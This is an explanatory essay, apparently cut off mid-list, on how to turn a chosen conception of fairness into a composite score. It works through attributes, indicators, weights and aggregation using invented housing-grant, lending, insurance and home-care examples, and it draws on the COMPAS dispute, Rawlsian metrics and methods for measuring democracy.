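# Turning a conception of fairness into a single score: attributes, weights and pitfalls

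## What a fairness score is made of

A fairness score is a single number that represents how fair a decision system, public service or institution is. An auditor might compute one for a bank's loan-approval software, or a health agency might compute one for a country's hospitals. Whoever computes the score measures several things related to fairness, decides how much each should count, and combines them with a formula.

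Statisticians have long built single scores for subjects other than fairness. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) mentions a 2006 review that listed more than 160 of them. The handbook defines an indicator as a measure drawn from observed facts that can show where a country (or a school, or a piece of software) stands in some area. A composite indicator combines several indicators into one index "on the basis of an underlying model". Most of the difficulty comes from the model, because for fairness the model is a view about what fairness requires, and people disagree about that.

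### From an idea to a number

Philosophers and lawyers distinguish a concept, which is a general idea, from its conceptions, which are specific interpretations of that idea. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Concepts and Conceptions* (2004), a primer for law students, traces the distinction to a 1956 paper by the philosopher William Gallie. In its example, all utilitarians want to maximise utility, but some take utility to be happiness and others take it to be pleasure. Gallie held that some moral concepts are "essentially contested", meaning that people will never agree on the criteria for applying them. John Rawls made the most famous use of the distinction in *A Theory of Justice*, which did not require so strong a claim. *Justice, concept of* (2015) quotes a passage in which he says that people with different conceptions of justice can still agree that just institutions draw no arbitrary distinctions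 between persons.

Suppose a city wants software to screen applications for grants to households that need help with housing. Two councillors agree that the screening must be fair. One means that equally needy households should have an equal chance of a grant, whatever part of the population they come from. The other means that the office should treat like applications alike and correct its mistakes. They share the concept of fairness but hold different conceptions of it, and more data about the software will not settle which of them is right.

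Nobody can observe fairness directly, so anyone who wants a figure for it must infer it from things that are observable. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many technical disputes over which fairness formula is correct are mostly disputes over conceptions of fairness, and so over values. They would rather have that argument in the open, because the people a system affects most can't easily take part once it turns into mathematics.

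A conception is still too broad to measure. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) break a conception into attributes, the parts that need to be measured separately. "Equitable distribution", for instance, might break into income level, access to healthcare and educational opportunity. In an assessment of a health service, income may matter less than access to medical resources, and whoever includes or excludes it should explain why. The choice of conception also needs a defence, which Buijsman and Veluwenkamp base on the concept's purpose in that setting.

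The word "attribute" can be confusing because computer scientists often use "protected attribute" to mean a personal trait, such as sex, race or age, that decisions should not depend on. Calling such a trait a "protected characteristic" distinguishes it from an attribute of fairness.

Each attribute needs at least one indicator, an observable quantity that stands in for it. Even a well-chosen attribute can have a poor indicator. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case close to the city's, which Human Rights Watch had reported. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system used monthly income, a sensible attribute, but measured it over a rolling one-month period that began when the claim was made. A person who received £1,000 in wages on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month, twice their actual income, and lose benefit.

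Indicators come in different units and ranges, so the builder first converts them to a common scale, a step called normalisation. A weight then sets how much each indicator counts, and a formula combines the weighted indicators into the composite score. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) formally defines such a composite under the name "contextual fairness", a fairness measure composed of other fairness measures, each with its own weight. The builder also has to decide whether to allow compensation, in which a good result on one attribute offsets a bad result on another, as happens in an ordinary average.

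The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* warns that defining the framework and the indicators may take up to two-thirds of a builder's time. This suggests that much of a score is decided before anyone chooses the weights.

### Outcomes and procedures, groups and individuals

The two councillors are on different sides of an old distinction between fairness of outcomes, which concerns who ends up with what, and fairness of procedure, which concerns how the decision is made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives reasons to doubt that a fair procedure is simply one that produces fair outcomes. When a coin toss decides which team kicks off, neither team had a claim to the kick-off beforehand, so only the toss can be fair or unfair. A criminal trial does have a right answer, which a good trial usually reaches, but a defendant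 who never had a proper chance to speak has grounds to complain about the trial whatever the verdict. The encyclopedia also cites psychological research from 1988 which found that people often care more about being treated fairly by an institution than about how they fare in the end.

An indefensible procedure can also produce outcomes that look fine. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp imagine an employer who fills jobs by lottery. Every group gets jobs at the same rate, but the arrangement "feels far from fair" because nobody looked at the applicants' merits. That employer would get a perfect score if only hiring rates counted.

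A separate choice is whom to compare. Group fairness compares rates, such as approval or error rates, between groups that differ in a protected characteristic. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar in the respects that matter for the decision receive similar outcomes. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) illustrates the tension with a hiring model that favours men. The employer adjusts the model to even out the rates, and a man who is then not offered an interview points to women with very similar qualifications who were.

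Both kinds of comparison have known weaknesses. An auditor who compares men with women, and then one race with another, can miss unfairness specific to black women. Comparing individuals requires a definition of which applicants count as similar, and it is unclear where that definition should come from.

Binns argues that group and individual fairness do not conflict in principle because they express the same moral concerns, and that the apparent conflict comes from unstated assumptions about what the decision is for and where the unfairness lies. That may well be right about the principles, but anyone building a score still has to compute a figure for each kind of fairness, and the figures may support different conclusions.

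Some complaints involve no comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates the complaint "I was treated worse than others" from "I was treated worse than I should have been". A household that loses a grant through a clerical error and cannot get the error fixed has the second complaint, even if the office is equally careless with everyone. Some scholars would call this injustice and reserve "unfairness" for comparisons. The city can reasonably want to measure it under either name.

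### Why anyone wants one number

Much of the demand for a single fairness score comes from people who must choose between products. Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, point out that many organisations deploy AI systems without the resources or knowledge to test them for bias. Testers also use different metrics, so their results are not comparable. One standard scale would let buyers compare systems, and a neutral third party could issue certificates based on it. *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment* (2022) also argues that comparing AI models requires a universal rating metric, and predicts that certification will become a legal requirement.

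Regulators and standards bodies have taken an interest. The 2022 Fairness Score's lead author works at the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, part of India's Ministry of Communications. According to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), a study group of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has included the score in a draft recommendation on evaluating conversational AI. A certificate also needs a pass mark, and *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) counts a system as fair if it gets between 0.9 and 1.0 on this score.

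Another reason developers want a single number is to have a target for training. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note that developers can build statistical fairness metrics into the training of an AI system. Training adjusts a model step by step to improve some quantity, so a developer who cares about two metrics must at some point decide how much loss on one is acceptable for a gain on the other. Even people who distrust a single score are strongly drawn to one. *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (2026), which presents a fairness benchmark for AI models, rejects the search for one "optimal" metric but still combines its many metrics into one overall score.

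The OECD handbook describes an ongoing disagreement over whether to combine indicators into a single score. "Aggregators" believe that such a score can capture something real and that it attracts the attention of the press and policy makers. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of separate indicators, which the European Commission's guide calls a scoreboard, mainly because they consider the weights arbitrary. The handbook also concedes to the non-aggregators that a composite score can hide a serious failing in one dimension and make the remedy harder to find.

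Some developers publish model cards, which list a system's accuracy and fairness metrics for each group without combining them into a single score. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp object that even a complete list leaves somebody to decide whether the results are acceptable. A model card for a loan system might give approval rates and two kinds of error rate for each group. A system can almost never do best on all of these at once, so the reader has to judge which matters most. If nobody publishes a summary, each buyer or official makes one privately, with weights that nobody else can inspect.

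Even how much metrics disagree is hard to measure neutrally. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) proposes a disagreement index that combines differences in the metrics' values with differences in how they rank the groups. The paper weights the two components equally and leaves the effect of other weights to future work.

The best argument for a composite score is probably that it lets the public see how its attributes are weighed and object to it. This is true only if the builder shows how they arrived at the score. The OECD says that users often misinterpret composite indexes because they cannot see what went into them.

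### Three systems for one housing grant

Suppose the city is considering three screening systems, A, B and C, and has chosen three attributes of fairness: access, consistency and correction. All figures below are invented.

To measure access, the city divides the share of eligible applicants who get a grant in the worse-served group by the share in the better-served group. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Consistency is the share of pairs of near-identical applicants in which both receive the same decision. Correction is the share of wrongful refusals that the office reverses on appeal within 30 days. A refusal is wrongful only if it breaks the city's own rules, since eligible applicants may be refused because other applications rank higher.

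| System | Grant rate, better-served group | Grant rate, worse-served group | Access ratio | Consistency | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 48% | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| B | 50% | 41% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| C | 40% | 38% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Access here concerns outcomes and compares groups. Consistency concerns procedure and compares individuals. Correction also concerns procedure, but it measures how often the office remedies a wrong it has done, without comparing people or groups.

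System C has the most nearly equal grant rates, but also the lowest rates for both groups. An eligible household from the worse-served group has a better chance under A (48%) than one from the better-served group has under C (40%), a difference the access ratio doesn't measure. C also leaves more than half of its wrongful refusals uncorrected after 30 days. System A treats similar cases alike and corrects most of its mistakes, but it has by far the widest gap between the groups. System B does not have the best result in any column.

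Without changing any figures in the table, the city can still make any of the three come first, including B, through its choice of scales, weights and formula.

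## Choosing the conception of fairness to measure

More data can't settle the two councillors' disagreement, so they need another way to argue about which conception to adopt. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp offer a two-phase method. The builder first asks what the concept of fairness is for in that setting, and picks the conception that best serves that purpose. The builder must then choose attributes, weights and finally a metric that follow from the conception.

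The method comes from conceptual engineering, a branch of philosophy that evaluates concepts and tries to improve them, much as astronomers did when they redefined "planet". It involves asking what a concept should do for people, which can differ from what it does now. For example, where courts punish marginalised groups more harshly, talk of "justice" may help to preserve that inequality, and nobody would want to base a measure on that role. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that the main purpose of the concept of fairness is to guide how people treat one another, to promote social harmony and trust. They expect the best conception to vary with the setting. A court might need consistent procedure and equality before the law, while a health service might need equitable access to care.

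Each weight also needs a justification, from evidence or argument, based on what the conception treats as important. A city that gave access half of the total weight would have to explain why, under its conception of fairness, access matters as much as all the other attributes combined.

### Bank loans and the worst-off

*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) starts from John Rawls's theory of justice and includes the case of a bank that uses an algorithm to grant or refuse loans. Rawls puts equal basic liberties first. He then allows social and economic inequalities on two conditions: everyone must have a fair opportunity to reach the better positions, and the inequalities must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The second condition, called the difference principle, concerns how well off the worst-off are in absolute terms, whereas most fairness metrics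 compare one group with another.

Buijsman derives a metric from this principle by asking which of the algorithm's possible results most changes the welfare of the worst-off. In lending, that result is a false positive, a loan to someone who turns out to be unable to repay it, because a default leaves the borrower in debt and with a worse credit record. So the bank should first compare groups by their false positive rate, the share of applicants unable to repay who get a loan anyway.

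The evidence on defaults came from a model by Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. They studied one round of lending to two groups with different spreads of credit scores. Write ρ(x) for the chance that a borrower with score x repays, g for the points a borrower gains by repaying, and l for the points lost by defaulting. The expected change in that borrower's score is then

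Δ(x) = g·ρ(x) − l·(1 − ρ(x)).

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 100. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying can expect to gain 20 points from the loan, and one with a 60% chance can expect to lose 10. The expected change in the group's mean score is the average of these gains and losses over the whole group, counting zero for everyone the bank refuses.

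Liu and colleagues compared a bank that simply maximised profit with banks that did so under a fairness rule. One rule required equal lending rates in both groups, and another required equal lending rates among people who would repay. Under either rule, the disadvantaged group's mean score could rise, stay the same or fall. Equal lending rates harmed the group when they led the bank to lend to many people who were likely to default, which could happen if the group was a small enough share of applicants. The profit-maximising bank never lowered the group's mean score, assuming that any loan profitable for the bank also helped the borrower on average. Liu and colleagues concluded that no general rule could identify the better criterion for every setting.

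The study by Liu and colleagues supports the lending case less well than Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest, because it never tested equal false positive rates. Equalising these rates does not necessarily remove the disparity in defaults, contrary to what Buijsman and Veluwenkamp write. If two groups each have 100 applicants, and 50 in the poorer group and 20 in the richer one could not repay, a false positive rate of 20% in both groups produces ten defaults in the poorer group and four in the richer. The bank could also equalise the rates by making more bad loans to the richer group, which would help nobody. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp do say that the rates should ideally be low as well as equal, and that the finances of the worse-off group are the final test.

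Liu and colleagues also assumed that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged on average, so in their main model a default always looks worse than a refusal. They acknowledged this and showed how to relax the assumption, which could easily be wrong for someone who needs a loan to keep a job or a home.

A more recent paper by Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), also uses a lending model and appeals to Rawls, but it counts the opposite harm to applicants, which is being refused a loan. Its Rawlsian rule minimises that harm for whichever group bears more of it, so it never lowers a group's acceptance rate. The paper shows that a bank would have done better by giving fairness more weight, once its loans had changed the population, if lending to disadvantaged applicants at its break-even point makes them less costly to the bank later than refusing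 them would. In that case, any weight on fairness below some threshold is a mistake, because a higher weight would have produced fairer results at no cost to the bank.

Two metrics can therefore both be based on Rawls while one penalises lending too freely and the other lending too little. Computer scientists have mostly taken a third approach. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) reports that Rawls's ideas entered their field through minimax fairness, which means choosing the system that gives the best result for its worst-off group, even if results remain unequal.

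A Rawlsian still has to decide which of Rawls's principles applies. Buijsman exempts hiring and education from the difference principle because they determine who can reach society's better positions. For these, he replaces the bank's metric with a causal test of whether social background affects a person's chances or, since good causal models are rare, with equal selection rates. For medical diagnosis, he expects missed cases to do the most harm, though he admits this is speculation. He also accepts that health could be placed under equality of opportunity, which would change the metric again.

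The difference principle also needs a lot of data. Buijsman discusses a mortgage study by Zou and Khern-am nuai in which a model corrected for bias approved 165% more black applicants than the uncorrected model. The overall false positive rate rose by 362%. Whether black applicants gained on balance depends on how many of them could repay, which the study did not report.

### Two kinds of solidarity in insurance

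Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take their other case, on insurance premiums, from a 2023 paper by Baumann and Loi that is also part of a doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). Baumann and Loi start from Aristotle's maxim that like cases deserve like treatment. An insurer might take this to mean that each customer's premium should equal that customer's risk, but insurers don't know anyone's individual risk of a car crash, only how often people of a certain kind make claims. Baumann and Loi therefore turn to the purpose of insurance, which is to spread costs and so provide some solidarity among the insured.

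Solidarity can mean two things here. Under risk solidarity, everyone in the pool shares all the risks equally, as in health schemes that charge the healthy and the sick the same. Under chance solidarity, people who face similar risks share the cost of bad luck, and people who face higher risks pay more, as in most car insurance.

Each conception has its own metric. For risk solidarity, the auditor checks how much premiums differ and whether everyone can afford them. For chance solidarity, the auditor checks sufficiency, which requires that among people who pay the same premium, expected claims are the same in every group.

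An invented example shows how much these conceptions differ. Low-risk drivers cost an insurer £300 a year on average, and high-risk drivers cost £600. Groups P and Q are the same size, but two-thirds of the drivers in P are high-risk, compared with one-third in Q. The insurer can charge everyone £450 or charge each driver according to risk.

| Pricing | Average premium, P and Q | Gap in average premium | Expected claims among people paying the same premium | Gap in expected claims |
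|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat £450 | £450 and £450 | £0 | £500 in P, £400 in Q | £100 |
| By risk | £500 and £400 | £100 | Equal in P and Q | £0 |

Each scheme is perfectly fair on one metric and off by £100 on the other. An insurer that has adopted chance solidarity should not score lower because group P pays more on average. An auditor who picked the difference in average premiums from a standard list of fairness metrics would be testing the insurer against a conception of fairness it had rejected.

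### How much the method settles

The method works best after somebody has chosen a conception of fairness. In the insurance case, that choice quickly narrows the range of suitable metrics, and the builder can explain why. Choosing the conception is much harder. Insurance exists to provide solidarity, but both kinds of solidarity fit that purpose, so it gives no reason to prefer one. "Social harmony and trust" is an even vaguer purpose, since supporters of almost any conception of fairness would probably claim that it promotes both.

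Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that they don't defend Rawls in the lending case and only appeal to his influence. They add that Rawls thought people would endorse his principles if they did not know what position in society they would occupy, which connects the theory to social harmony. This gives the choice some support, though philosophers have disputed the argument for decades. They also concede that a Rawlsian might reject chance solidarity in insurance, since the least advantaged could do better if other people subsidised their risks. They advise stating the conception and the reasons for it.

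A 2021 proposal by Loi and Christen, as Buijsman describes it, avoids choosing one conception of fairness. It scores each algorithm on six moral principles and weights each principle by the probability that it is true. Buijsman objects that there is no principled way to set the weights, and that deciding between whole moral theories may be harder than deciding which lending error does more harm. He seems to be right, because the proposal replaces a choice the public could follow with probabilities that nobody knows how to check.

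The city's choice of conception can reverse the ranking of the systems, even when the table is the same and no weights have been set. On access alone, a councillor who wants equal chances will prefer system C. A councillor who follows the difference principle will look only at the worse-served group's grant rate and will prefer A, because that rate is highest under A and lowest under C.

### Disputes over metrics

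Jacobs and Wallach count fairness among the essentially contested ideas. Their main example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that black and white defendants with a high-risk rating reoffended at the same rate. Both statements were correct, but a tool like this can't satisfy both standards when reoffending rates differ between groups.

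Jacobs and Wallach argue that Northpointe and ProPublica were measuring different things. Northpointe's standard requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone who receives it, while ProPublica's requires the burden of mistakes to fall evenly, so more statistics would not have ended the argument.

Northpointe's standard is also essentially the sufficiency measure that Baumann and Loi recommend for car insurance. It may suit an insurer, whose job is to spread costs among people with similar risks. A court deciding whether to lock someone up has a different job, and a defendant whom the tool wrongly rates as dangerous has a stronger complaint than a driver who pays £50 too much. The purpose of a decision therefore helps in choosing a measure of fairness, though it doesn't fully settle the choice.

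Some disputes over a metric, however, are about facts rather than values. Two people who both want to help the worst-off can disagree about whether defaults or refusals hurt poor applicants more, and better data could settle that. Jacobs and Wallach allow for such cases by separating disagreements over how to measure one conception of fairness from disagreements over which conception to use. The COMPAS dispute also involves a factual problem. Both sides count a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so their figures are distorted where the police arrest black people more readily.

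### Spelling out a conception for generative AI

A loan algorithm says yes or no, but a chatbot produces text, and it is much less clear who gains or loses from a paragraph. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, try to make conceptions explicit by dividing unfairness into three components. One is the harm or benefit at stake. Another is the set of morally arbitrary factors, such as race, which should make no difference to it. The last is the set of morally decisive factors, such as need or merit, which can justify different treatment. If b is the harm or benefit, s the arbitrary factors and d the decisive ones, a system is fair when

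F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

for every d and any two values s and s′. In words, among people who are alike in the decisive factors, harms and benefits follow the same distribution whatever the arbitrary factors.

They applied this scheme to three published metrics for stereotyping in generated text. One counts words that mark a group out as unusual, another compares the sentiment of two texts whose prompts differ only in a detail such as nationality or occupation, and the third rates the emotional tone of individual words. All three are meant to measure much the same harm, but their scales can't be compared, and none allows for any decisive factor. Two of them treat occupation as morally arbitrary, so if a model writes about an exhausted janitor and a relaxed office worker, the difference in tone counts as bias, even though it may partly reflect real differences in pay and hours.

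Truong and colleagues do not say which factors belong on which list, and they acknowledge that people will disagree. For example, a paid subscription seems a decent reason for better service, but it excludes poorer users. Still, a conception in this form is much easier to debate than the word "fair".

### Who should choose

Whoever builds the measure often chooses the conception of fairness. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, argues that such decisions are a mostly unseen form of governance. An engineer who decides what counts as "fair" sets a rule for everyone the system affects. Calling a system fair on a narrow definition can also entrench the inequalities that the definition leaves out.

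Panels of experts are a common alternative. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that a panel still needs reasons for its choice, which expertise in statistics or law does not supply. Truong and colleagues want the people a system affects to have real influence over the measure, because those people may judge the severity of a harm differently from outsiders. They accept that members of a community also disagree with one another.

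For a public service such as the housing grant, the elected council should probably adopt the conception of fairness in public, after hearing from applicants, especially those the office has refused. The company selling the software should have no say. One weakness of this arrangement is that the worse-served group may also be a minority of voters. Publishing the conception gives that group something definite to challenge, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen.

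### The case against measuring ethics at all

LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark compares a system's answers with correct ones, so an ethics benchmark presupposes that there are moral facts and that its makers know them. But philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist. Some think moral claims express emotions, and others think all moral claims are false.

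LaCroix and Luccioni mainly criticise the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Researchers have proposed using such dilemmas to test machines. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the answers show what people say they prefer, not what is right, and that philosophers design dilemmas to have no agreed answer. They consider the objection that one can test whether software recognises unicorns although unicorns don't exist, and reply that this works because people agree on what a unicorn looks like. They also argue that even if moral facts exist, no set of test cases could cover the rare situations a system will eventually meet.

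Part of this is convincing. A company whose system does well on the Moral Machine data shouldn't advertise it as ethical on that basis. But unless moral facts don't exist, the argument from moral facts shows at most that benchmark makers are assuming something they haven't justified. The argument from rare cases applies to tests of almost anything, including medical software, and people generally respond by testing more and claiming less. LaCroix and Luccioni answer that the stakes are higher in ethics. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that benchmarking ethics is impossible.

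Other critics of benchmarks draw a milder conclusion. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin criticise a widely cited test of language models and conclude that a valid test would require a clear understanding of ethics and how it relates to observable facts. *Making Intelligence*, a position paper, argues that the makers of any benchmark cannot avoid choosing values and so should consider those values.

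LaCroix and Luccioni propose asking which values a system follows, and whose, instead of whether it is ethical. A fairness score is compatible with this proposal if it is reported with the conception of fairness it measures. Their objection applies to "System B scores 0.82 for fairness", but not to "System B scores 0.82 against the conception that the council adopted in March", because the second statement does not depend on any moral facts. A resident can accept that figure and still say that the council chose badly.

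### A conception for the housing grant

The city has fewer grants than households in need, so the households that miss out need a reason to accept the result. Fairness therefore depends on procedure as well as outcomes. Unlike a loan, a grant that goes to the wrong household leaves no debt, but a wrongful refusal may cause a family to lose its home. The error to watch for is therefore wrongful refusal, the reverse of the lending case.

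The council also has to choose between equal chances and the best possible chance for the worse-served group. Suppose it chooses equal chances and decides to report the number of grants separately. The drawback is that system C can then do well on access despite its low grant rates. Both councillors can sign the text below, partly because it leaves open which of its requirements matters most. They will have to decide that when they set the weights.

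> The city has fewer housing grants than households that need them. It screens applications fairly when it gives eligible households in equal need an equal chance of a grant, whatever their sex, race or age; gives near-identical applications the same decision; and promptly reverses, on appeal, any refusal that broke its own rules. The published eligibility rules define "need", and differences in need can justify different decisions. This conception does not cover the number or size of the grants, which the council decides in its budget and reports beside the score. The council adopted it after hearing from applicants, including households refused a grant, and any resident may ask the council to reconsider it.

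## Breaking the conception into attributes

The council has described fair screening in words. To score a system against that description, someone must first divide it into parts small enough to measure. Political scientists have been putting numbers on democracy since the 1950s, and their mistakes are instructive. *Why Choice Matters* (Giebler, Ruth and Tanneberg, 2018) describes early indices that confused the properties of democracy with its consequences and often relied on whatever data were available. Researchers who used them reached contradictory findings on how democracy relates to economic inequality.

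In 2002 the political scientists Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen proposed a framework for judging democracy indices that separates three tasks. Conceptualisation means deciding which attributes make up the concept and how they fit together. Measurement means choosing indicators and scales and scoring each country. Aggregation means combining the scores. They concluded that no index of the time handled all three satisfactorily. Dividing a conception of fairness into attributes is part of conceptualisation, and better data won't correct a mistake made at that stage.

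### A procedure and its tests

Munck and Verkuilen (2016), in *Trazendo de volta a mensuração*, explain the choices behind an index they built for a United Nations report on Latin America. They divide electoral democracy into four attributes: suffrage, clean elections, free elections and elected offices. They phrase each attribute as a question and note what it excludes. For clean elections, the question is whether voting is free of irregularities that keep voters from expressing their preferences. This attribute excludes whether the winner can take office, because that belongs under elected offices. They omit turnout from the index because it depends on what citizens do as well as on what the state guarantees.

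The same approach works for fairness:

1. Turn each requirement in the conception into one question about the service.
2. Beside each question, write what it excludes and whether another attribute covers it.
3. For each pair of attributes, ask whether a service could do well on one and badly on the other. If it couldn't, merge them.
4. Imagine a service with perfect results on every attribute, and ask whether it could still be unfair under the conception. If it could, an attribute is missing.
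5. Decide whether a good result on one attribute can make up for a bad result on another.

*Conceptualization and Measurement*, a methods handbook chapter by Munck, Møller and Skaaning, sets out two logical tests that steps 3 and 4 put into practice. Attributes at the same level should not overlap, and together they should cover the whole concept. The chapter also requires a theoretical justification for including or excluding each attribute. The employer who hires by lottery fails step 4, because hiring rates can be equal even if nobody reads the applications.

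Covering every attribute is hard. Munck and Verkuilen admit that they excluded some possible components of democracy because measuring them would have required opinion surveys. That is a reasonable budget decision, but the expense of a survey has no bearing on what democracy is. A builder in the same position should keep the attribute in the tree and mark it as unmeasured, so that readers can see what the score leaves out.

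### Redundancy and conflation

In their framework, Munck and Verkuilen identify redundancy and conflation as two faults in how people organise attributes. *Glossary Week 3*, a short student glossary, defines redundancy as two or more variables measuring the same thing, and conflation as putting a variable under an attribute it doesn't belong to.

Suppose a bank averages three figures into a fairness score: the gap between men and women in approval rates, the gap in refusal rates, and the share of appeals it handles properly. It approves 70% of men and 55% of women, so it refuses 30% of men and 45% of women. Both gaps are 15 points, and they will always be equal because the bank refuses everyone it doesn't approve. The bank has counted one attribute twice, unintentionally giving it two-thirds of the weight.

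Using several indicators for one attribute is not redundancy in this sense. Munck and colleagues recommend it because each indicator has its own errors, which a second one helps to reveal. The bank could estimate its approval gap from both past files and test applications, as long as the two estimates belong to one attribute and share its weight.

Munck (2022) distinguishes effect indicators from cause indicators in *Measuring Democratic Governance*. Effect indicators are symptoms of one underlying thing, like several thermometers in the same room. They should roughly agree, and losing one only makes the measurement somewhat less precise. Cause indicators make up the thing itself, so dropping one changes what the score measures, and they need not agree. The attributes of fairness are cause indicators, so an office can be consistent but slow to correct its mistakes.

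Conflation is harder to spot. Møller and Skaaning (2021), in *Varieties of Measurement*, find it in two well-known indices. The Bertelsmann Transformation Index, published by a German foundation, includes the stability of democratic institutions, so it mixes how democratic a country is with how long its democracy is likely to last. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index counts how much citizens trust democratic institutions and how satisfied they are with them.

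An auditor could easily make the same mistake with the housing grant by using applicants' satisfaction to measure fair procedure. If the council doubled the budget, more households would get grants and satisfaction would probably rise. The procedure would then appear fairer, even though the office handled applications exactly as before.

If public trust counts towards the score, the city cannot use the score to find out whether fairer screening increases trust. Trust is an even more tempting addition, though, because Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give it as part of the purpose of having a concept of fairness. *Chasing the Wind*, an assessment of democracy in the Philippines, cites the sociologist Kenneth Bollen, who advised that "distinct concepts should be treated distinctly". He objected that when one index covers both democracy and stability, a researcher who finds that it is correlated with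 something else cannot tell which of the two is responsible.

Whether something is a conflation depends on the conception. Møller and Skaaning accept that there are good arguments for a broad understanding of democracy, but they object to the reason the Economist's researchers give, which is that a democratic culture helps democracy to work and survive. That is a reason to call such a culture a cause of democracy rather than a part of it. The same check works on a proposed attribute of fairness. If its supporters argue that it helps to bring fairness about, or that fairness leads to it, it should go in a separate study. If they argue that lacking it would in itself make a service less fair, it may belong in the tree.

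### Attributes that are necessary and attributes that can substitute

A list of attributes is incomplete without a rule for how they combine. In *Social Science Concepts* (2006), the political scientist Gary Goertz contrasts two structures. In one, a case must have every attribute to fall under the concept. In the other, which he calls family resemblance, no single attribute is necessary, and a case qualifies by having enough of them.

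Schneider (2010), in *Issues in Measuring Political Regimes*, writes these structures with the logical operators AND and OR. His minimal democracy needs an elected government AND a reasonably well-functioning state. He says that index makers frequently neglect whether the score preserves this logic when they combine the indicators. Munck similarly says that they tend to use a default formula and offer little justification for it.

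Fairness can require every attribute in a set or only one of them. A fair criminal trial needs an impartial judge AND a chance for the defendant to speak, and even a very patient hearing does not make up for a bribed judge. But an applicant who wants to contest a refusal may need only a written appeal OR a hearing in person, so an office that offers either one well has done enough.

Many attributes come in degrees, so the builder also has to ask whether more of one can offset less of another. One way to test this is to imagine the worst possible result on one attribute and perfect results on the rest. Suppose system C gave every group the same chance and treated similar applications alike, but never reversed a wrongful refusal. If the council would not call that system fair at all, correction is necessary for fairness. If it would call the system mostly fair with a serious defect, the other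 attributes can partly compensate for the lack of correction.

I suspect most councillors would say that below some level of correction, nothing else can make up for the shortfall, but above that level some trade-offs are acceptable. That position is coherent, but the council needs to write it down before anyone picks a formula, because a plain average would ignore the threshold.

### A tree for equitable distribution

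Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give income level, healthcare and education as sample attributes of equitable distribution. A society can distribute these goods fairly or unfairly, and an auditor can't tell from the list which has happened. If incomes rise only for the richest tenth of the population, average income goes up, and an auditor who measured "income level" by the average would report a more equitable distribution. The attributes can also overlap. Where people pay for their own doctors and schools, income partly determines healthcare and education.

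Buijsman and Veluwenkamp offer the list only as an illustration, and they tell the builder to ask whether the elements together capture the conception. When they discuss weights, they mention "income equality", which does supply a standard, but they don't say why incomes should be equal rather than, say, sufficient. Munck criticises the African Peer Review Mechanism, under which African governments review one another, for a similar gap. The mechanism relies on a list of items or questions, which he considers at best a starting point, because whoever fills in the rest can do so for political reasons.

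Defining an attribute of distribution requires stating what the service distributes, among whom, and by what standard. A home-care service distributes hours of care, waiting time and mistakes, and the hours it offers may differ from the hours people receive. It might owe fairness to all residents or only to those who have asked for help, and an auditor could compare individuals or groups.

The standard makes the largest difference. Equality gives everyone the same amount. A standard of need gives more to people who need more. Priority to the worst-off gives the next hour of care to whoever is doing worst. Under sufficiency, everyone must reach some minimum, and inequality above it doesn't matter. In the invented example below, three patients need 4, 8 and 12 hours of care a week, and the service has only 18 hours to give.

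| Standard | Patient who needs 4 hours | Patient who needs 8 hours | Patient who needs 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| In proportion to need | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Priority to the largest unmet need | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Minimum of 4 hours, the rest by remaining need | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Priority leaves every patient two hours short. The last row combines two standards because a minimum alone would allow many divisions, including the equal one. The patient with the middle level of need gets six hours in every row, while the patient with the greatest need gets from six to ten.

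It would be a mistake to score the service on both equality and need as attributes in the same tree. Munck and colleagues distinguish a hierarchy of kinds, which sorts things into types, from a hierarchy of parts, which divides a whole. An attribute tree is a hierarchy of parts, but equality and need are rival kinds of fair distribution. When needs differ, no division of the 18 hours can score perfectly on both, so the service would lose marks however it divided them.

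Suppose the home-care service adopts this conception: everyone who needs care gets a decent minimum, any care beyond that is given according to need, and nobody waits longer because of sex, race or age. The tree then has three attributes, each with its own answers to the three questions.

- Equitable distribution of home care
  - Minimum care
    - What: hours of care received each week
    - Among whom: all residents who need care
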